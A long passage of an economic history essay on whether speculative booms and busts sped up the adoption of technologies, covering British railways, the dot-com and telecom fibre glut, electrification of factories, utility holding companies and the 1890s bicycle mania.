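The engineer John Hawkshaw said in 1852 that government planners would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines" and bypassed many towns. None of the other experts present contradicted him. This was only an opinion, and the evidence from the Railway Board is mixed, since some critics attacked it for favouring direct lines and others for opposing them. Still, Odlyzko's argument seems strong enough to treat Casson's 25% as an upper estimate of what planning could have saved in the 1840s. The argument applies less well to the 1860s, when engineers knew more about traffic, and Odlyzko thinks a more centralised approach would have worked better by then.

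The historian William Quinn told Harford that the inefficient layout has caused problems "right up to the present day". Bad management also contributed to the network's poor performance. Crafts, Leunig and Mulatu found that managerial failure was common among the big railway companies before the First World War, because they faced neither strong competition nor effective regulation.

### What the railways were worth, and when

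In the 18th century, coal carted ten miles by road typically cost twice its price at the pit, according to *The development of the railway network in Britain*. Canals had already made transport much cheaper in the places they reached, so railways brought the greatest benefit elsewhere.

To make up for investors' poor returns in 1850, the railways had to provide the public with roughly £4 million of benefit beyond what customers paid. The whole industry had about £240 million of capital and returned 3.3%, so it would have needed another £4 million that year to return 5%, the average that railway bonds and preference shares paid. That is about 30% of what customers paid the railways. The network was therefore worth its cost that year if travellers and traders would on average have paid 30% more to avoid going back to coaches and canals. This seems quite likely, given the price of moving coal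 by road.

But this average includes the good lines of the 1830s. The lines from the mania earned perhaps £1,250 a mile each year and cost about £35,000 a mile to build. With running costs at half of revenue, they returned 1.8%, so they were worth building only if customers valued the service at nearly twice what they paid. That's plausible for a district's first railway, but not for a second line between the same two towns that took much of its traffic from the first.

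The benefits also arrived late. Laing estimated in 1869 that the revenue of English railways grew by 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, a line that began with annual revenue of £1,250 a mile would take about 35 years to earn a 5% return. Investors in the 1840s had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles within about six years, but Britain's did not reach about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s. By 1905 railways took in £109 million a year, more than the £60 million that investors had implicitly expected half a century earlier.

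Even so, the booms probably brought railways sooner. Between 1833 and 1843 the network grew by about 184 miles a year. If it had continued at that pace, Britain would have had about 3,500 miles in 1851 instead of 6,890, and would not have reached 6,890 until about 1869. But that pace was the result of the first boom, so without any booms Britain might have built even more slowly. On the other hand, demand for railways was strong, and Parliament could have helped to pay for them, as governments did in most other countries.

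The evidence for the 1860s is more direct. By then few people would knowingly buy ordinary railway shares, and Odlyzko thinks companies would have built very little if investors had understood the likely returns. The alternative was some form of public funding or planning, which he expects British politicians would have taken a long time to agree on. So the third boom probably did speed up construction, because the investors who paid for it were deceived. But many of its lines were among the least useful of the three booms, so there was less benefit in getting them early.

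## The dot-com crash and the cheap fibre it left

Much of the optical cable that American companies laid in the late 1990s carried no data for years after its builders went bankrupt, whereas British trains kept running after every crash in railway shares. The cable is still the usual modern example of a bubble that left something useful behind.

Accounts of the dot-com crash often merge two busts that happened at about the same time, one in the shares of internet companies and the other among the telecoms companies that built networks for them. Odlyzko (2008) estimates in *Technology manias* that real investment was $10–20 billion for the dot-coms and about $150 billion for American telecoms.

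### What happened to the dot-coms

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, a loss of 77%. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold in just over two years, then lost 80% in nine months.

Goldfarb and Kirsch use the online toy shop eToys to illustrate the thinking behind these prices. At $86 a share, eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in one day as eToys did in all of 1999. eToys was losing money deliberately, following a strategy called "get big fast" that many well-funded dot-coms shared. It sold cheaply to win customers before anyone else did and expected profits to follow from volume. Its shares had fallen to $6.25 by November 2000 and were at nine cents when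 it closed in March 2001.

Many dot-coms, unlike eToys, survived the crash. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) took 1,142 funding requests sent to one venture capital fund and followed the 788 internet firms that got as far as offering something for sale. In 2004, 48% were still operating, including those another company had bought. On average, about 14% closed each year, close to the 15% rate for both carmakers between 1900 and 1909 and television makers in the early 1950s. CIO Index gives a similar survival figure for a larger group, reporting that 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses remained active for at least two years after the Nasdaq's low.

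Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that the boom may have produced too few internet companies. If founders believed that only the first big company in each market could survive, they would have stayed out of any market that already had a company like eToys. The survival rate of dot-coms is weak evidence for this, because a small website costs little to keep going and a surviving firm may not be profitable, but it is much better evidence against the common belief that nearly all dot-coms failed.

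Their funding data matter more for the idea that a crash brings discipline. Investors in venture capital funds could not easily tell a modest, sensible start-up from another eToys, so they cut funding for both. New commitments to internet funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Venture capitalists may have learned by then which strategies worked, but they had little money left to act on what they had learned.

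### Traffic that was supposed to double every 100 days

Telecoms companies built so much fibre because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom. UUNet's chief scientist gave the figure in 1997, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the general public online, but afterwards it only doubled each year. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. If so, adding cables would have raised its traffic figures and made it seem to need more cables.

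Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that the industry also applied the internet's supposed growth to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for only a tenth of American long-distance bandwidth. The table extends Odlyzko's 1997 growth rates over the next four years, with the 1997 total set at 100.

| Use | End of 1997 | Yearly growth | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
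| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The result is a fourfold rise, the same as Odlyzko's estimate of how much demand actually grew. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total would have grown about 2,500-fold.

Capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years. Companies laid enough fibre to make the long-distance network five times longer. The remaining factor of 100 came from *wavelength multiplexing*, which sends many colours of light down one strand of glass, each carrying its own stream of data. By late 2002, a single strand with 80 colours could carry 800 gigabits per second. According to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, Odlyzko put the average traffic on the US internet backbone at about 300 gigabits per second. One strand could not have replaced the backbone, since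 the traffic was going to different places, but multiplexing was making extra strands unnecessary while companies were still laying them.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

The best-known figure for the glut is that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026) repeats it, citing Dreazen, who credits the research firm TeleGeography but doesn't explain what counts as "in use".

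A strand can be *lit*, meaning that equipment is sending light through it, and still carry very little traffic. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) describes how easily people confused lit strands with used capacity. In 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that traffic took up 3% of available capacity on average and that 35% of strands were lit. People then repeated the 3% figure as if it described cables. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) reports further estimates from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA).

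| Estimate for the US | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TeleGeography, in Dreazen | 2.7% | "Installed fiber" in use, undefined |
| Merrill Lynch, in Hardy | 3% | Average traffic, as a share of available capacity |
| Merrill Lynch, in Hardy | 35% | Strands lit |
| TIA, in Lightwave | 25% | Long-distance strands lit |
| TIA, in Lightwave | 45–75% | City strands lit |
| TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World | 10% | Strands carrying traffic |
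| TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World | 10% | Colours in use on those strands |

The 2.7% figure probably compares traffic with what some part of the network could have carried, rather than giving the share of strands in use, which TeleGeography put at 10%. In August 2002, TeleGeography reported that business internet connections in the top American markets came to less than 3% of lit long-haul capacity, according to WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002). The figure may come from that report, though nothing confirms it. Either way, it is poor evidence that 97% of the cables lay idle.

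Some idle capacity is also normal. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass that goes into it, so companies lay up to 432 strands at once and light them as demand grows. They also need spare capacity for peaks and breakdowns. Merrill Lynch's analysts said in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) that average use was only about 15% between 1985 and 1990. Their revised estimate for 2002 was not far below that, at 10.7%. There was a glut, but it was mostly in unlit strands between the largest cities.

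### Global Crossing's bankruptcy

Global Crossing ran cables under the Atlantic and then across much of the world. Its history is a good test of the third step, in which a bust makes assets cheap, though the test is a little unfair on the company. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, recalls that its business plan correctly assumed demand would double each year. The plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea cable, ships and permits. But rivals got them, inspired by the belief that demand would grow much faster, and Global Crossing faced far more competition than it had planned for.

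Global Crossing spent $7 billion on a network linking more than 200 cities, and its market value peaked at about $48 billion (Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia*). It filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Two Asian companies, Hutchison and ST Telemedia, offered $750 million for 79% of it, but the creditors rejected this as too low (the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*). In August the creditors accepted $250 million for 61.5%, after an auction that attracted only three credible bids (CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*). Hutchison later withdrew, and ST Telemedia took over its half.

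At that price, all the shares in the reorganised company were worth about $407 million. Creditors also received $200 million in new notes and $300 million in cash, according to Converge Digest. The shares and notes together were worth about $600 million, less than 9% of what the network had cost. What the creditors received was worth about $660 million, or five cents for each dollar the company owed. A Gartner analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the deal was basically "a free network for Hutchison."

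The bust made the network cheap to buy, but the price customers paid for bandwidth had already collapsed. According to Mark's *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (2002), a 155-megabit-per-second line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002, a fall of more than 90% before anyone had bought Global Crossing. Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002) reported that from April 2002 the price of the same capacity between New York and London rose slightly every month, while prices on most American routes fell by only 2–4% over the period.

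Competition between companies that had all built too much therefore caused most of the fall in prices, while the original owners were still in charge. Dreazen expected networks that had shed their debts to undercut everyone else. This may have happened later, since Global Crossing was still in bankruptcy when prices steadied, but by then prices had already fallen by 90%.

### Internet use through the bust

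If the crash caused a more sober and useful kind of adoption, internet use should have picked up some time after 2000. The equipment maker Cisco's estimates of worldwide traffic, collected in *Internet traffic*, show no such change:

| Year | Petabytes a month | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 1999 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | 84 | 3.0 |
| 2001 | 197 | 2.3 |
| 2002 | 405 | 2.1 |
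| 2003 | 784 | 1.9 |

Internet traffic more than quadrupled in the two years after 2000, while the Nasdaq lost most of its value. The percentage growth rate slowed, as it tends to when the base gets larger. An analyst quoted by Laser Focus World thought that American traffic doubled in 2001 and grew by 85% in 2002. American online retail sales also kept rising, though more slowly than during the boom.

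After the crash, network construction slowed much more than use did. International internet capacity had more than doubled every year since the invention of the web browser, but in 2002 it grew by just under 40%, according to Light Reading's *Global Internet backbone growth slowed dramatically in 2002* (2002).

Traffic is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people swapping music files produce a lot of it. But the steady growth is fairly strong evidence that the crash didn't set off adoption. It also suggests that the price of long-distance bandwidth wasn't holding people back, because a 90% cut should then have made traffic grow faster, and growth slowed slightly instead. Odlyzko had also noticed that traffic at SWITCH, the Swiss university network, and elsewhere roughly doubled each year even where there was no shortage of bandwidth.

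### Was fibre the bottleneck for YouTube?

In the popular account, given in TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*, the leftover fibre later carried Netflix and made cloud computing affordable.

The dates only loosely fit the idea that cheap fibre led to new services. YouTube opened in 2005 and Amazon began renting out computing power on a large scale in 2006, by which time much of the fibre had been in the ground for five years or more. In the meantime, viewers' home connections changed. In January 2002, The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* described a hair salon that had no fibre connection, although crews had dug up its street 28 times to install lines. According to a widely quoted figure, only about 5% of business buildings had a connection, though Laser Focus World could not establish where the number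 came from.

Odlyzko warned in *Internet growth myths*, during the boom's last phase, that a fibre glut would leave the "last mile" to the customer as one of the main constraints. Builders had avoided this part of the network because it cost more, according to an industry figure quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Broadband did not reach half of American households until about 2007. Most of those connections used existing telephone and television cables that the phone and cable companies had upgraded, so they depended little on dark fibre.

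A rough calculation suggests that the long-distance fibre laid by the end of 1997 might have met demand for years after the crash. If carriers had laid no more but had installed the new multiplexing equipment on every existing strand, capacity would have risen 100-fold by the end of 2001 and demand fourfold, leaving room for demand to grow another 25-fold. If demand had then doubled every year, the network would have filled up in the second half of 2006. If demand had grown by 50% a year, which is close to the rate TeleGeography later reported for international capacity in Europe and the United States (in Cablefax), the network would have lasted until about the end of 2009.

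This overstates the case for the old network. Some older fibre didn't suit the new equipment, and the busiest routes would have filled up years before the average one. Still, YouTube could probably have started without the extra cable.

The boom may also have led to better equipment. Odlyzko argues that the technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans", meaning that the wild forecasts gave equipment makers a reason to improve multiplexing quickly. If so, the equipment was more useful than the new fibre, because it let carriers send far more data through each strand, old or new.

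The popular story is more convincing for cloud computing. Data centres exchange large amounts of data with each other, and they can connect to long-distance fibre without waiting for upgrades to home connections. TechFinitive points out that carriers could light an existing strand for a fraction of the cost of digging a new trench. Spare strands therefore probably made cloud services cheaper to run, although multiplexing would have cut the cost of bandwidth anyway.

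### The trenches lasted better than the glass

By April 2006 carriers were beginning to light dark fibre as demand picked up, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006). Sources disagree on how much of it they ever used. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says the industry eventually used all the dark fibre from the boom. Odlyzko's impression in 2023, from talking to people in the business, was that much of it never carried traffic because better fibre had come on the market.

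He had heard that carriers instead reused the ducts. They had commonly laid four and pulled cable through only one, so they could later push newer fibre through the empty ones without digging. Magorian, replying in the same discussion, thought the vast majority of the old long-distance fibre was a standard type that should still work. Neither had a count, and Odlyzko asked the list for data. Both could be right, since a strand can be usable but not worth lighting when there is a better one. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that much of the cost of a cable is in the digging and ducting, which lasts for decades.

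Some of the fibre laid during the dot-com boom has only recently found a buyer. In July 2026 Verizon announced a deal worth well over $1 billion to connect Google's data centres with dark fibre (Fierce Network, *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers*, 2026). Verizon had installed some of its dark fibre in the 1990s and early 2000s, and much of it had gone largely unused for years, according to TechRadar's *Verizon scores $1 billion Google deal to connect its data centers* (2026). The old fibre hasn't removed the need for new cable, though. The network company Zayo plans more than 8,000 miles of new long-distance routes by 2030 (Tomás, *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*, 2026).

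A payment that arrives 25 years after the cable was laid is also worth much less to whoever paid for the cable. At a discount rate of 5%, $1 billion in 2026 is worth about $300 million in 2001. Odlyzko estimated in 2008 that about $100 billion of long-distance fibre had been wasted, apart from some indirect benefits, so it would take a great many such deals to change that conclusion. But he judged the dot-coms a "roaring success" for society, because Yahoo alone had more than paid for all the failures.

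## Electricity and the slow reorganisation behind productive use

Internet use grew steadily through the dot-com crash, so something other than the crash determined how fast it grew. Electricity is a good case for finding out what that might be, because engineers and factory managers left detailed records of how they learned to use it. American factories began running machinery on electric motors in about 1883, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s. In between, companies had to redesign their factories and machines, and utilities had to make power cheap.

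Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that it is used across the economy and prompts further inventions. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares electricity with the computer to explain why a rapidly improving technology can spread for years while productivity grows slowly.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole system turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

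Factories replaced this system in stages:

1. **One motor for the old shafts.** At a textile mill in Connecticut, an electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.
2. **Group drive.** In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. Each workshop could run or stop independently, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%.
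3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes and better lighting took the place of the overhead belts.
4. **New buildings.** Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so companies could build light, single-storey factories where materials moved in a line from one machine to the next.

The energy saved by electric motors hardly mattered, because fuel was at most about 3% of production costs and even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%. But in 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories with motors often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering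 meetings and probably overstate the typical gain. Still, some factories clearly benefited long before national productivity figures improved.

### Why most factories waited

Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The machines also had to be adapted to individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30% of their models. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some owners also struggled to imagine a factory where everything had to be different.

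David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked well enough. Suppose an old plant costs 80 a year to run, and a new one would do the same work for 65 but cost 200 to build. If investors want a 10% return, the new plant costs 85 a year in total, so the owner keeps the old one. At 7% it costs 79, and replacing the old plant makes sense. A boom that makes capital cheap can therefore speed up reorganisation, while a crash that makes it scarce slows it down.

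Factories also needed cheap power. In 1909, 64% of their motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves, but by 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities. Utilities had built large stations with steam turbines, which made power more cheaply than steam engines did, and alternating current let them send it over long distances. Their rates, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. Some utilities also helped factories reorganise. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and provide the engineering work for free.

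Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s. But output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year in the 1910s, compared with 5.6% in the 1920s. Buying motors was therefore not enough, and how factories used them probably mattered more. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used unit drive, but power capacity per unit of capital provides indirect evidence. It hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were switching to unit drive, which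 needs many more motors.

Changes in the labour market helped electricity raise productivity. Congress restricted immigration after the First World War, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker, and Henry Ford had shown them one way to do it with his assembly line. David and Wright think that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, though fast-growing industries may simply have built more new plants, which would have been electric anyway.

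### What the 1882 bust did to British electricity

Britain had a large boom and bust in electricity shares at the start of the industry, in the London bubble over Charles Brush's arc lamps. If a crash clears the way for useful investment, Britain should have benefited early.

British electrical companies raised almost £2.2 million from investors in 1882, but averaged only about £150,000 a year from 1883 to 1886, according to Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025). Much of the 1882 money never paid for any equipment. In August 1882 the directors of the Anglo-American Brush company distributed all the cash that the "little Brushes" had paid for their rights as a special dividend, along with bonuses for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The company's £4 shares had sold for £39 at the height of the boom, according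 to the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were worth £1.

By the end of 1885, all but one of the smaller Brush companies had closed. They sold their equipment at fire-sale prices, which fits the third step of the claim. But there was no rush of new users, and the cheap second-hand equipment made it harder for the remaining manufacturers to sell better machines. Robert Hammond, whom Kennedy and Delargy consider arguably the country's most competent electrical engineer, had started public electricity supplies in three seaside towns in 1882. He had switched to a rival's generators, but he could not raise more money and wound up his company in 1885.

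By 1891 the United States had almost 2,000 central power stations, while Britain, by one count, had only 25 in 1889. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* gives these figures and lists several rival explanations for the gap. Two of them, the law and cheap gas, could have held Britain back even without a crash.

The Electric Lighting Act became law in August 1882. Parliament had been considering it for three years, so it would probably have passed even without a crash. It allowed a local authority to buy out an electricity company after 21 years for no more than the second-hand value of its equipment. Investors started putting money into supply companies again in 1887, when they expected Parliament to extend this period, and Parliament extended it to 42 years in 1888. This timing suggests that the law had been holding them back.

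Kennedy and Delargy reply that determined companies could get round the Act. One in Liverpool strung its wires over rooftops so that it didn't need permission to dig up the streets. It earned its shareholders 9.3% a year. Companies that local authorities eventually bought earned about 11% a year on average. Those are good returns, but the sample can't include companies that the law deterred from starting.

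The record of equipment makers helps to separate the effects of the bust from those of the Act, which regulated the supply of electricity but not the manufacture of generators. In 1883 Maxim-Weston had to offer new shares at a 75% discount, and in 1887 Anglo-American Brush sold only 1,354 of the 5,000 shares it offered. Investors' distrust therefore seems to have done damage of its own, although the Act may also have hurt equipment makers by leaving them with fewer power companies to sell to.

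In 1885 gas cost 47% less in London than in New York, while electricity probably cost 10 to 40% less in Britain than in the United States. Arc lamps in American cities cost about a third more than the gas lamps they replaced. If electricity was 25% cheaper in Britain, the same arc lighting would have cost nearly 90% more than gas in London. This fits with a bid that Chelsea's local authority received for electric lighting, which was double its gas bill. Price can't be the whole explanation, though, since New York was willing to pay over three times the price of gas for the brighter light. In *Shorting the Future* (2020), Kennedy and Delargy found that neither gas nor regulation had a perceptible effect on the industry's stock-market launch in 1882. But they based this on share prices, which don't show how many lamps British cities would have bought later.

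Sir William Siemens's death in November 1883 was also bad luck. He had just completed an ambitious electric railway in Ireland, and his brother in Berlin then turned the London company back to telegraph cables.

The bust probably added to Britain's delay in adopting electricity, but the delay had so many causes that nobody can say by how many years. There is little sign that the bust sped anything up. When British companies began building power stations in earnest after 1888, the country had few capable equipment makers left, and electricity stayed expensive.

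### Insull and the American holding companies

The great financial boom in American electricity came late, when factories had already done much of their switching to electric power. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, merged small utilities to serve them from large, cheap power stations. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) dates the start of the era of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, to 1912. David and Wright credit holding companies with bringing investors' money into regional networks, which helped make power cheaper.

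By the 1920s, some utility holding companies had become dangerous. Up to ten layers of companies could sit between the top and the bottom, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* describes how holding companies charged their own utilities excessive fees and borrowed heavily to buy more. Suppose a utility earns 8 a year, pays 5 in interest and passes the remaining 3 to a holding company, which owes 2.5 in interest on its own debt. If the utility's earnings fall by 10%, to 7.2, it can still pay its lenders, but the holding company receives only 2.2 and defaults. With ten layers, even a small fall in earnings could bankrupt the companies at the top while the power stations kept running.

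After the 1929 crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, and another 23 missed interest payments, according to the SEC Historical Society. Insull's companies collapsed in 1932, and he fled the country.

The boom paid for useful networks, but the bust came too late to have caused the change in factories. The productivity surge of the 1920s was over by then, and growth in manufacturing output per hour slowed to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. Over the same period, total output grew by 3%, while hours worked fell by 12% and capital by 15%. Manufacturers were mostly producing the same amount with less labour and capital, so few had a reason to build new plants. Most of this was due to the Depression rather than to the utilities' failures in particular.

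### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes time and money, and national statistics mostly miss what that spending creates. Statisticians record a company's purchase of a motor as an investment, but if its engineers spend a year working out a better layout, their wages are recorded as a cost and the layout isn't counted as output, even though it may be worth more than the motor. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the *productivity J-curve*.

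Suppose a company has 100 units of effort and moves $R$ of them from production to reorganisation. If each unit left in production makes $a$ units of goods, measured productivity is:

$$P = \frac{a\,(100 - R)}{100}$$

The table follows a company that spends 5 units a year on reorganisation for three years. The gains in the third column are invented.

| Year | Effort spent on reorganising | Goods per unit of production effort | Goods produced | Goods plus reorganisation, valued at cost |
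|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.02 | 96.9 | 101.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.04 | 98.8 | 103.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 | 106.0 | 106.0 |

Total effort is always 100, so the goods produced are also an index of measured productivity. This index falls by 5% in year 1 and is still below its starting point in year 3, even though the company has been improving since year 2. It rises by 7.3% in year 4, but only about 2 percentage points of that come from better methods, and the rest comes from people going back to production. Measured growth is too low while the company reorganises and too high when it stops.

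This effect is probably too small to explain most of what happened with electricity. If factories had gradually moved 5% of their effort into reorganisation during the 1910s and moved it all back in the 1920s, measured growth would have been about half a point a year too low in the 1910s and half a point too high in the 1920s. That would explain about one point of the rise in annual growth in output per hour between the two decades, which was more than four points. Most of the gain came late because factories hadn't yet reorganised, rather than because statisticians had missed it.

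Output per unit of capital roughly followed a J-curve, halving between 1879 and 1919 and then recovering. But about three-fifths of the fall had happened by 1899, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power, so something other than electrification must have caused most of the fall.

A more general objection to the J-curve is that it can fit any productivity figure. Its supporters can take low productivity as a sign that companies are still reorganising and high productivity as a sign that the reorganisation has worked. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve, argues that weak national figures in 2026 would not rule out later gains from AI, and that the costs of adjusting to it are not directly observable. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that national productivity figures can't disprove the J-curve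 for many years. A technology that will never bring gains looks much the same early on. If the reorganisation in the table had failed, the company would have produced 95 in each of the first three years, instead of 95, 96.9 and 98.8.

Evidence from individual companies is more useful. If the explanation is right, companies should be putting real effort into reorganising, and those that have finished should be doing better than similar companies that haven't started. Crocker's descriptions of factories suggest that this was true of electricity by 1901. But someone who drew the right conclusion from them would still have waited almost 20 years to see it in the national figures. David and Wright also warn that the history of electricity can't show when, or even whether, computers will bring a similar surge. Survivorship bias may make patience look wiser than it is, because economists know about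 these long lags from technologies that eventually succeeded.

### What set the pace

Britain provides a check on the American story, because cheap power came later there. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, which built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright note that productivity in British manufacturing grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than in the late 1920s, whereas productivity growth slowed in American manufacturing. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

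In each country, the gains followed cheap power from large networks. In the United States they came before the crash of 1929, and in Britain they came more than 40 years after the bust of 1882. Falling power prices help to explain why American factories changed in the 1920s rather than the 1890s. The first half of the switch to motors achieved so little because factories still had to be reorganised. Regulation also affected both countries, as American utilities largely escaped control by city governments and could build regional networks, while most British ones had to stop at the town boundary. Higher wages explain some of the American surge too, and nobody has cleanly separated how much each cause contributed. Together, these causes explain the timing reasonably well without a crash.

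As Perez argues, a crash can still matter through the reforms that follow it. Insull's failure helped bring about the 1935 law regulating holding companies, and EBSCO's *Insull Utilities Trusts Collapse Prompts New Federal Regulation* also links the failure to the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, which helped bring power to farms. Private utilities had left most farms without electricity, so this may be the strongest case that an electricity bust widened durable use. Britain, however, got its grid without a comparable collapse. According to Kennedy and Delargy, the government acted because the First World War had shown how far the country had fallen behind.

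## Collapses that were followed by retreat, including AI's own

Electricity belongs on any list of technologies that outlived a bust, because Britain eventually got its grid. Such lists rarely include technologies that shrank or stalled afterwards, and people usually leave out the collapses in bicycles, nuclear power, clean technology and AI. The results of these collapses varied a lot. British bicycle makers recovered in about ten years. American utilities did not start building any new reactors for 36 years, and expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1980s, never regained their market.

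### British bicycles after the mania

Air-filled tyres and better steel frames made cycling comfortable in the 1890s, and by 1896 British factories were making 750,000 bicycles a year. Quinn compiled an index of cycle shares from old newspapers in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (2016). The index more than tripled between January and May 1896, then fell 76% from its peak by the end of 1898. Nearly 700 cycle companies floated on the stock market between 1895 and 1897, according to *Wheeler-Dealers* (Quinn and Turner, 2020).

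Much of the money was never spent on factories. In April 1896 promoters bought the Pneumatic Tyre Company for £3 million, added some smaller firms' patents, and floated the result a month later as Dunlop for £5 million. Patents, goodwill and similar items made up £4.26 million of Dunlop's £5.24 million of assets, and investors had mostly paid for an existing business.

The case for calling this a bubble is strong. Cycle companies' average dividend fell from 18% of the shares' face value in May 1896 to 1.4% in 1899, and Quinn found that prices were too high even for investors who would have accepted an unreasonably low return. He also found no sign that cycle shares moved more and more closely with the rest of the market, as Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 explanation of such booms requires.

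By 1910, 113 of the 134 companies whose fate Quinn could trace no longer existed in their original form, though a few had merged on good terms. Most of the lasting successes came from moving into other products. Dunlop made tyres for other vehicles, Triumph made motorcycles and Rover made cars. Raleigh became a global bicycle company, but only after a private buyer took it over in 1908, when it was in serious financial trouble.

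Cyclists did much better than shareholders. Fashionable customers lost interest in 1897, and American makers were cutting their prices. That July, Rudge-Whitworth cut the list price of its standard model from £20 to £12.60, and by 1908 it was selling a bicycle for £5.75. Rivals also cut their prices, often reluctantly, and installed automatic machinery to lower their costs. British bicycle exports fell from £1.43 million in 1897 to £0.53 million in 1900 and didn't regain their 1897 value until 1909. The number of bicycles exported probably recovered sooner, since each one had become cheaper.

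This case is better evidence than the dot-com crash that a bust can cause durable use, because losing rich customers pushed manufacturers to sell to poorer ones. But the slump in sales caused this shift, and it would have had much the same effect even if nobody had speculated in the shares.

The United States had a bicycle slump at the same time, with a worse outcome. In 1899, 44 manufacturers merged to form the American Bicycle Company, which closed many of its plants, lost money developing cars and went into liquidation in 1902. Americans bought about $29 million worth of bicycles and parts in 1899 and only $4 million in 1904. Bicycles had become cheaper there too, but adults were turning to cars, and manufacturers increasingly designed bicycles for children.

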